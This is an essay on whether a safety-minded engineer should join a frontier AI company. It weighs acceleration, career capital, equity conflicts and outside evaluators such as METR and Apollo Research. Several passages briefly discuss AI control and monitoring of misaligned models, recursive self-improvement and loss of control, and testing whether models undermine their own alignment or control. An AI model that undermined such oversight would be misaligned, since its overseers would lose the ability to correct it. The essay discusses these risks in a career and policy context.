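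Anthropic's hardest decisions are still to come. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, before competitors do. Anthropic says recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. Amodei has promised to stop if the company can no longer build AI safely. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. An engineer on a general team is relying on Amodei's promise, with little evidence about how the founders would behave when so much was at stake.

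### Joining to learn

Some engineers instead take a general job to gain career capital (skills, contacts and credentials) that they hope to use for safety work later. This plan doesn't require much trust in the company. An engineer could learn to run large training jobs at a company they thought was reckless, then take that knowledge to an independent evaluator.

80,000 Hours considers frontier companies among the best places in the world to learn about AI. It thinks career capital can matter more than direct impact for people just starting out, since junior staff achieve less and have longer to use what they learn. The argument is weaker for a programmer with ten years' experience, though 80,000 Hours also applies it to people changing careers. Carlsmith, who was already well known in the field, expected to learn a great deal at Anthropic and counted this as an important reason to try working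 there.

However, the engineer may do harm while learning. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that this harm is tiny, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the field. This estimate is probably too low, because an engineer at a frontier company is likely to affect the best models much more than a typical conference author does. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical work, and recommends looking hard for somewhere else to learn first.

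It can also be hard to leave. Pay often rises for those who stay, colleagues can gradually change a person's views, and governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire somebody who still owns shares in a company they examine. After Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, nearly all of its employees were millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Some can now afford to take a much lower salary elsewhere, but their large shareholdings would lose value if AI development slowed.

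The plan also takes time. Amodei warned in September 2026 that powerful misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An engineer who finds that plausible has little reason to spend three years on general infrastructure before starting safety work. One who expects the dangerous period in the 2030s could reasonably spend a year or two learning first, preferably with a set date for moving on.

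## The case for taking only jobs aimed at reducing risk

Some engineers who worry about AI risk think the job matters more than the employer, so they would turn down most jobs at even the most careful company but accept a few at a careless one. For example, a security engineer may reduce risk at OpenAI even if the company as a whole increases it, and an engineer who speeds up Anthropic's pretraining may increase risk even if Anthropic is the best of the companies.

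80,000 Hours holds a version of this view. It thinks people in jobs aimed at specific dangers, such as the theft of model weights, can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. They may also do better work there than outside because they have stronger models, more compute and more knowledgeable colleagues. 80,000 Hours applies this view to its job board, which in November 2026 listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all under the label "AI safety, policy & security roles only". The board excludes general engineering jobs at Anthropic too, despite the company's better reputation.

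### The rule against acceleration

The rule of thumb from 80,000 Hours is "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and faster progress leaves less time to learn how. 80,000 Hours thinks the great majority of jobs at frontier AI companies speed up progress. Engineers who improve training algorithms speed it up directly, while salespeople, recruiters and designers do so indirectly by making the company more successful.

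The time argument matters more if there is less time left. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) calls it quite plausible that transformative AI will arrive within five years. If it does, anything that brings it forward by six months removes at least a tenth of the remaining time.

The most important exception 80,000 Hours allows is for safety work that also speeds up the field. RLHF is the standard example. Most researchers consider it an alignment technique, and it has helped companies control their models, but it also made the models much more useful and so arguably sped up AI as a whole. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research has done so. An engineer therefore can't assume that every job on an alignment team reduces risk.

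Another exception applies if slower progress now would mean faster progress later. If companies stopped improving their models for three years while factories kept making chips, the first company to resume could train a far larger model at once, and society would have had no practice with anything in between. This argument seems weaker while companies are competing for every chip they can get, because few chips are sitting idle. 80,000 Hours also accepts that an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by staying ahead of careless ones. This is the same argument made for general engineering jobs, and it requires the same trust in the company's leadership. Some people reject all these exceptions and think it is never acceptable to speed up AI before there is a plan to make it safe.

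80,000 Hours is unconvinced by some engineers' argument that if they refuse a harmful job, the company will just hire somebody else. An offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, and would therefore do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that companies are short of talent. If so, hiring one more engineer gets more work done. The same reasoning makes safety jobs more attractive, since many of them are hard to fill.

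### Reinforcement learning since 2024

To apply the rule, an engineer needs to know which work speeds up progress most. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours had the impression that scaling (training larger models with more compute and data) contributed most. It thought better architectures, algorithms and data might also matter a lot. Post-training work, such as fine-tuning models and building applications, seemed to contribute least, because scale, data and algorithms would do more to improve the next generation of models. But 80,000 Hours added that better products attract investment, which pays for more scaling.

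An engineer who followed this ranking might have joined a reinforcement learning team as a fairly harmless way into the industry. The next month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the compute used for this training rose more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3. It rose similarly from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

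In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that provide a good check on the ranking. They compare models' abilities with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, something after pretraining must have caused the difference. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's numbers for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of a general capabilities index.

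| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5, which had much better pretraining, scored only 10 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude Sonnet's score rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, while its loss barely changed. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

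Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that progress had sped up on three of four broader measures, and that reasoning models were improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes at about the same time, such as letting models use more compute to answer. Those three measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

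Some researchers still think pretraining matters most. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training draws them out. OpenAI went on to train models for step-by-step reasoning because GPT-4 could already make good use of it. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on extra compute, and that most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Pretraining and reinforcement learning also seem to reinforce each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that better pretraining predicts better results from the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning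 grows with total compute.

Pretraining may therefore still rank first under the rule, but a job on reinforcement learning infrastructure now belongs close to it. Even if Pachocki is right that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has, people can't use or misuse those abilities until somebody draws them out. The old ranking probably still holds for smaller post-training jobs, such as adjusting a model's tone or fitting it into a customer's software.

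### Good work at a harmful company

A job could pass this test at a company that does more harm than good, and Carlsmith thinks that can be enough to justify taking it. Employees generally strengthen whatever their company is already doing, but one person's work may push in a better direction strongly enough to outweigh that effect. Carlsmith knows several safety-focused people at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall, and he thinks they are right to be there. He has the same intuition about Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who do safety research at Anthropic.

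Carlsmith says each job needs its own assessment, with some allowance for bias. He also asks whether it is ethical to work for a harmful institution even when the results are good, and answers mostly by intuition. His argument shows that a company being harmful isn't a sufficient reason to refuse a job there, but an engineer still has to show that the particular job does enough good.

The main difficulty is that safety staff also help the company succeed. Their research can improve the product, as RLHF did, and they can also improve the company's reputation. A reader commenting on *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* asked 80,000 Hours whether its job recommendations gave the companies a "halo effect", since people associate 80,000 Hours with doing good. Carlsmith worries that his move to Anthropic will suggest he approves of the company more than he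 does, and he published a long account of his disagreements partly to prevent this. An ordinary engineer could do the same, but far fewer people would read it.

Safety staff can also make the next model arrive sooner, as Anthropic's delayed training run suggests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the run was delayed at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.

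How much safety work speeds up a company depends on what the company would do without it. If the company would start training on schedule anyway, its safety staff add protection and hardly any speed. If it would wait, good safety staff do speed it up, but the model it trains is also safer. So the objection about speed is strongest at the most careful companies, where extra speed is least worrying. The objection about reputation is strongest at careless companies, which have more to gain from looking responsible. Both are good reasons to value a safety job somewhat less than its description suggests. Neither seems large enough to cancel the benefit of work that clearly reduces a serious risk, but they could easily cancel the benefit of a safety job that achieves little.

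### Ten people at a careless company

If the job matters more than the employer, a safety engineer might do the most good at a company that has few others. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the damage from misaligned models. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company in a great hurry where only ten employees take misalignment seriously.

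The ten have some freedom because the company lets staff start their own projects, but they have little political capital. Their safety measures must require few resources and be easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will drop any that get in the way of other people's work. They can stay only as long as letting them carry on is easier than firing them. Shlegeris still thinks that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk by putting safety measures into practice, collecting evidence of danger, and using research by the much larger number of worried people outside the company.

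In the discussion below the essay, Shlegeris says that he usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He says the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, because many people there would already try to implement reasonable safety techniques, so one more adds much less. Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. His point about Anthropic is probably stronger now. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others.

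Several commenters thought Shlegeris far overestimated what the ten could do. One, drawing partly on experience at Google, argued that almost anything useful affects other people's work, since even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone. Others pointed out that the company might confine its most important project to a small trusted group, or stop hiring people concerned about AI safety.

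They also disagreed about compute. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's compute budget. Ten people out of 1,000 researchers would get 1% if compute were divided by headcount. One commenter defended 3%, arguing that some of the ten's requests would be obviously reasonable. The commenter with experience at Google suggested 0.3%, arguing that the company would value the ten's work less than other people's, but thought they could still do useful safety work with that.

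Anthropic's figures support the lower estimates. In the sample week in July 2026, about 6% of its research compute went to safety. If research uses half of Anthropic's compute, safety gets about 3% of the total, the same share that Shlegeris assumes ten people would get at a company that hardly cares about safety.

Commenters on both sides agreed that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would struggle and that at least some of the group would need unusual drive and political skill. A programmer who has spent ten years persuading other teams at a large company to adopt new systems might be better suited to the work than a brilliant researcher. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it can't show how much such people achieve in practice. But unless their influence is close to zero, the comparison with Anthropic still holds, and an engineer who mainly wants to implement known safety measures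 may do more at a company they trust less.

### Three offers

Suppose the programmer has offers to protect model weights at OpenAI, to build infrastructure for Anthropic's interpretability team, and to build research tools for all of Anthropic.

| Offer | Who benefits most directly | How it could speed up AI | How much the employer's conduct matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Anyone a thief could harm with the model | Makes it easier to start training the next model | Little |
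| Interpretability infrastructure engineer | Interpretability researchers and auditors | Some findings also improve training | A fair amount |
| Research tools engineer | Safety and capabilities researchers | Makes capabilities experiments faster | A great deal |

The security job is the easiest to accept. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is. Security work may bring the next model closer, but one engineer adds little to that effect. Even if 100 people could divide the work behind Anthropic's six-week delay perfectly, adding one more would shorten the delay by less than half a day. The security work protects the model's weights for as long as they are worth stealing.

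The interpretability job also fits the rule, although the engineer might never do any research. 80,000 Hours thinks jobs that support a safety team are often helpful, such as an operations role that improves the team's coordination with the rest of the company. Some of the benefit will go to the product, as when Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's unexpected changes of language to faulty training data. The job's value also depends more on the employer, since an audit does little good if executives ignore it. Shlegeris's point about Anthropic lowers that value only partly. One more person may add little to the company's own precautions, but faster interpretability research could help every developer if Anthropic publishes the results.

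The research tools job is hard to judge. The rule is against work where acceleration is *a* primary effect, and a tool that makes every experiment easier clearly has that effect. But the tool may also have a large effect on safety research, and 80,000 Hours says the rule isn't decisive when the reduction in risk probably outweighs the increase, so an engineer could use the same article to justify taking the job or turning it down.

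Who uses the tools matters most. If safety researchers ran only 6% of the extra experiments, in line with their share of research compute in the July sample week, each of their experiments would have to do about 16 times as much good as each of the others did harm for the tools to do no net harm. If they ran half, the good per experiment would only have to equal the harm. Their real share could be inside or outside that range, because people's use of a tool needn't match their use of compute, and it would vary from one tool to another.

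Anthropic has to make a similar judgement. For two weeks after training a new frontier model, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it exempts safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work falls into each category. Suppose a tools engineer wants to use the new model during those two weeks to fix the program that launches everybody's experiments. The engineer could reasonably call that safety work, capabilities work or both.

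The job may also change after the engineer accepts it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. At Anthropic, people have recently transferred the other way, into safety work, and most of the first few dozen came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. So a research tools engineer might end up doing safety work, but the company's leaders would decide that. Anyone who doesn't want to rely on them should turn down the third offer unless safety researchers will be the tools' main users.

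## The case for working elsewhere

Some engineers would turn down all three offers, including the security job. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon put their view bluntly when he resigned in September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, quotes him calling the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

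Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Anyone who wants such a law has a reason not to help build the technology in the meantime. But Sanders also relied on insiders when he argued that the people building AI admit it could threaten humanity's future.

The two sides hold fairly similar views of the danger. Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon's post that Coxon was right about what Anthropic's staff believe. Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks a wiser world wouldn't let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence yet, but he went to work there anyway. He tells people who want a halt that it would mainly give more time for safety research, which somebody would still have to do. He also thinks companies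 can help bring about a halt, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

### Less time to prepare

The main argument against most of these jobs is that they speed up the development of dangerous systems. A critique of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum supports this with the history of the company's founders, drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Several of them helped scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly because they wanted a model good enough to test safety techniques on. In 2020 they also published scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, compute and weights. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Google's executives held back until ChatGPT alarmed them, although their head of research had been urging them to invest. The critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because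 of OpenAI.

Nobody can test that guess, but the episode makes it hard to believe that a few safety-minded people have no effect on the pace of AI development. Jones mentioned that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers to show how much engineers could do for safety, but it also shows how much they can speed up AI development. An engineer who joins a company of 5,300 people today will have far less influence than one of the few dozen who built GPT-3.

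An engineer's work may also affect other AI companies. 80,000 Hours thinks that faster progress at one company could speed up others through competition, leaks and published research. But companies compete for the same limited chips, staff and investment, so what one company gains can leave less for the others.

Defenders of fast progress reply that delay creates risk later, because chips would keep accumulating and make later progress more sudden. OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend developing and releasing models quickly. 80,000 Hours notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also pursuing large compute ventures, which casts doubt on his sincerity but doesn't refute the argument.

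This reply assumes that chips would accumulate whatever AI companies did, but factories make them in large part because of demand from those companies. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can sign such contracts because investors and customers like its models, so an engineer who improves the models also helps to pay for more chips.

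The reply also concerns a temporary halt, after which companies could suddenly use all the hardware they had stored. An engineer who turns down a job slows a company slightly but doesn't cause it to stockpile hardware. Stockpiling is therefore a serious problem for Sanders's bill to solve, but it isn't a good reason for a programmer to accept an offer.

### Making a company look careful

The essay that criticised 80,000 Hours' job listings also raises a concern about "align-washing", in which a company points to its alignment staff to look responsible, and so avoids stricter laws and attracts more idealistic engineers.

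A commenter asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. The author would prefer the companies not to hire for jobs that are close to ceremonial, and to admit openly that they are racing ahead. Another commenter thought even a ceremonial job could be worth having, because capabilities researchers might take the danger more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who worried about it, and because only employees can blow the whistle. The author thought the value of safety staff depended on whether any of them would actually do so.

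An unknown programmer adds almost nothing to a company's reputation with voters or legislators, but the effect on friends could be larger. If the engineer in a group of friends who worries most about AI joins Anthropic, the others may conclude that working there is fine and take jobs on pretraining. The engineer can reduce this effect by telling these friends plainly about their objections to the company.

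### Too much talent in one company

By Glass.ai's rough count, Anthropic employed 119 of the 373 safety workers at four companies, or almost a third, and it has since moved many more staff into safety. Carlsmith accepts that this concentration is a problem. People who work together may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer. If Anthropic fails or changes direction, much of the field will too.

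Carlsmith joined anyway, mainly because he thought his work on Claude's character was notably better done there, but also because he expected to benefit from having many colleagues with similar concerns. The first reason applies to few engineers. Someone who builds software for testing models could do much the same work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, or at a government institute. But the argument gives little reason to avoid other companies, and could even be a reason to choose OpenAI over Anthropic, as Shlegeris's point about ten people suggests.

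### Shares worth millions

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while protesters outside called for a freeze on AI (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The company had priced the shares at $83. They closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

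News reports put the average Anthropic employee's stake at about $44 million. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* bases this figure on employees' options to buy 1.77 billion shares and awards of another 1.03 billion. At $83 each, these 2.8 billion shares are worth about $232 billion, or $43.9 million for each of the 5,300 staff. The calculation leaves out what employees must pay to exercise their options, which averages $2.91 a share, or about $1 million per employee.

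Employees' holdings vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 600 Anthropic employees have more than $100 million each and that 96% of all employees have more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates a lower number, about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million. Sacra counted only vested equity, which employees have already earned, and assumed a lower share price. Both estimates come from models, because Anthropic's filing doesn't list individual holdings.

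An engineer who joins now won't get a windfall like this. Early employees can buy shares for an average of 52 cents under options granted up to 2023, while a new employee's award will presumably be priced close to the market value. The newcomer's stake may be a fairly ordinary incentive. Managers and senior researchers are a larger worry, because they help decide whether a model is safe to release and may stand to gain or lose tens of millions of dollars depending on the decision.

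Employees can't quickly remove the conflict by selling their shares, either. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell up to 35% more after the company reports its 2026 results. The Tech Portal reports that restrictions on the rest can last up to 180 days, or until mid-May 2027. Even an employee who sells at every opportunity will still hold more than half their shares until then.

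Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and that Anthropic adds three times as much. Later employees can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic adds an equal amount. An early employee who pledges $10 million sends $40 million to charity. Even if that employee isn't greedy, the causes they support lose money if Anthropic slows down. The seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, have the same conflict.

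On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*. The recent six-week training delay is some evidence that he means it, but it is a small sacrifice compared with dropping out of the race.

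Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now. He admits that choosing safety over profit could cost employees a lot of money, which might bias their judgement or give them a reason to prefer something worse for the world. But he values what the money could do for charity, his family and his freedom to choose later work. He said he would give the shares up if he came to think he should, and he tries to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value.

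In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, another Anthropic employee said the shares had almost no influence on their decisions. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, which seems right. One remedy Carlsmith discusses is to pay safety staff the same total amount entirely in cash, which would remove this conflict without paying them less than capabilities staff.

80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to stay ready to quit by keeping savings outside the company and regularly asking whether they could still leave. One simple way to stay ready is to live on what an outside job would pay. Coxon left two months before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Leaving is presumably harder with millions of dollars about to vest.

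### Colleagues and public speech

Colleagues may affect a person's judgement more than money does. The employee who played down the shares thought so, and said the pressures included having a high-status job and feeling in the know. 80,000 Hours expects most people at these companies to be honest about the good they think they are doing, but points out that they work there partly because they believe in the company's decisions. A new engineer who asks them whether the company is safe will therefore get a biased sample of answers.

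Carlsmith's defence is that he published his main views before he joined and plans to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic. He doesn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they may sometimes be right. Most programmers have no such public record, but before starting they could write down what would make them leave and give a copy to a friend outside the industry. 80,000 Hours warns against socialising only with people whose income depends on the company's success.

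Carlsmith also settled in advance what he could say in public. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but he can write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. This arrangement works well for a well-known writer who can negotiate, but an engineer may get less generous terms. OpenAI once used departing employees' equity to keep them quiet, so it makes sense to ask for the rules in writing before signing.

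### Engineering jobs outside the companies

80,000 Hours recommends several kinds of outside employer:

- government bodies, especially the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute
- organisations that test models or study how to control them, such as METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and FAR AI
- academic groups, including those at MIT, Cambridge and Berkeley
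- think tanks that do technical work on AI policy, such as RAND
- companies that build AI products without advancing the most capable models

Engineering work elsewhere is often similar to that on a company's safety teams. For example, Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave. METR lists projects on autonomous abilities, monitoring systems and AI incidents. METR also needs good security, since attackers stole one of its keys for using public models this year and later probed its systems.

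The last group on the list is mainly useful for learning. An engineer could gain experience training and running models at a medical AI company, for example, without working on the frontier. This makes career capital a weaker reason to join a frontier company, although the engineer would see less of how the most capable models behave.

Jobs outside frontier AI companies generally pay less. 80,000 Hours says government institutes have trouble recruiting because they can't match company pay. Nonprofits have no shares to offer, so even a nonprofit that matched the $405,000 minimum salary for Anthropic's Research Infrastructure job would pay much less in total. For someone worried about the incentives described above, though, having no shares is partly an advantage.

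At least some of these organisations have money to hire. METR announced in August 2026 that it had received about $71 million in commitments over six months. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, including computing and office space, that would pay for about 140 people for a year. Anthropic's newly rich employees may soon give much more to outside safety groups. That would help the groups grow, but it could also make them depend on the share price of a company they are supposed to criticise.

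### Outside evaluators at company desks

Outsiders have usually had less access to models, data and staff than a company's own researchers. Since October 2026, a few people employed elsewhere have had much of the access that insiders have. Six METR employees have laptops, desks and internal tools at Anthropic broadly comparable to those of its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI announced a narrower programme with four organisations a month later.

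| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; publishes without approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, especially in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
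| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | On site for six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes |

METR has more access and independence than Anthropic's other outside evaluators. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

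Apollo Research's work at OpenAI has tighter rules. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just for being unfavourable. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it, such as that a team skipped a test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

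Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's promise.

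Working for an evaluator doesn't guarantee independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. A month after the essay was written, Anthropic announced METR's publishing rights, which meet part of the objection. But METR still can't stop a training run, and its staff may face some of the same social pressure as Anthropic's.

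Independent evaluators don't face the same financial pressure as a company's own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Working for an evaluator is now a real alternative to joining a company's own evaluations team for an engineer who wants to examine frontier models without a financial stake in the results. However, the teams that evaluators embed in companies are very small, so most people they hire should expect to work from outside. An engineer who wants to fix problems rather than find them will still usually have more opportunity at an AI company.

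Moving between the two may also be hard, especially for an engineer who still owns shares in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anyone who hopes to try both kinds of work should ask about such rules before accepting either job.

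## How much engineers speed up research

No public study measures how much one engineer or tools team speeds up research at a frontier AI company. The closest evidence is private. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw data on headcount and on the "attribution of progress to specific staff" when it examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, but Anthropic redacted the details from the public version. There seems to be nothing comparable from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

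Even with full access, it would be difficult to measure cleanly how much engineers speed up research. A company would have to assign engineers to research teams at random, wait several months, and compare the teams' progress, which has no natural unit. Indirect evidence can still narrow the range. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much saving time could speed up research. AI coding tools provide something like a natural experiment, since they have given Anthropic far more engineering than it could have hired. If that extra engineering only doubled the pace of research, one more engineer probably adds very little just by writing code.

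### An hour a week for 200 researchers

If a four-person tools team saved 200 researchers one hour a week each, it would save 200 hours a week, which is as much as five people work full time and one person's time more than the team uses. The team would break even at 48 minutes per researcher. If only 20 researchers used the tool, the four-person team would save just half of one person's time.

The saving continues after the tool is finished. If the team found another weekly hour to save every three months, each researcher would be saving four hours a week after a year, and together they would be saving the working time of 20 full-time people. The team would probably do worse than this, because the easiest savings come first and old tools need maintenance.

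Saving a researcher an hour also doesn't always add an hour of research, since they may have been reading a paper while they waited for an experiment to start. But a ten-minute fault in the middle of a difficult problem can delay a researcher by much more than ten minutes, because they have to work out again where they were.

The researchers save one hour in 40, so they do about 2.6% more work. If the company has no other researchers and their time limits progress, each of the four engineers helps the company finish a year's research a little over two days sooner, which would be a very good result for one person.

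### The limit on faster engineering

A company can also speed up the engineering part of research without speeding up the rest. If engineering takes up a share *f* of research time and becomes *k* times faster, research as a whole becomes 1/((1−*f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster.

For example, a project might need 100 hours, 40 of them for engineering. If engineering becomes eight times faster, those 40 hours shrink to five and the project takes 65 hours, a speedup of about 1.5 times. Even if engineering took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 1.67 times.

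| Engineering's share of research time | Twice as fast | Eight times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to its own organisation. Code review became a bottleneck there, and staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. None of the three companies publishes the share of research time spent on engineering, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is right. For an eightfold speedup in engineering to double the speed of research, engineering would have to take up about 57% of research time.

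The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which is probably too pessimistic. When code is quick to produce, a researcher can test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which one to try. Economists often model this kind of substitution with a Cobb-Douglas function, which here means raising the increase in engineering output to the power of its share. With an eightfold increase and a share of 0.4, the speedup is about 2.3 if code can replace a fair amount of other work, compared with 1.5 if it can't replace any.

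### More code than research

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their value.

Anthropic reported even larger figures in its October prospectus. It said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This multiple and the earlier one may not count code in quite the same way, but it is hard to believe that engineers became more than five times as useful over one summer.

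Some of the extra code is probably padding, since models can write more than a task needs. Some of it is for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and old clean-up tasks. For example, Anthropic would presumably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on Claude's 800 fixes to one class of error, so the fixes were worth less to the company than that time. If Claude's code is one and a half times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains isn't worth much, the eightfold increase in code is only about a 2.7-fold increase in useful code. The more optimistic formula then gives a research speedup of only 1.5 times.

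In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

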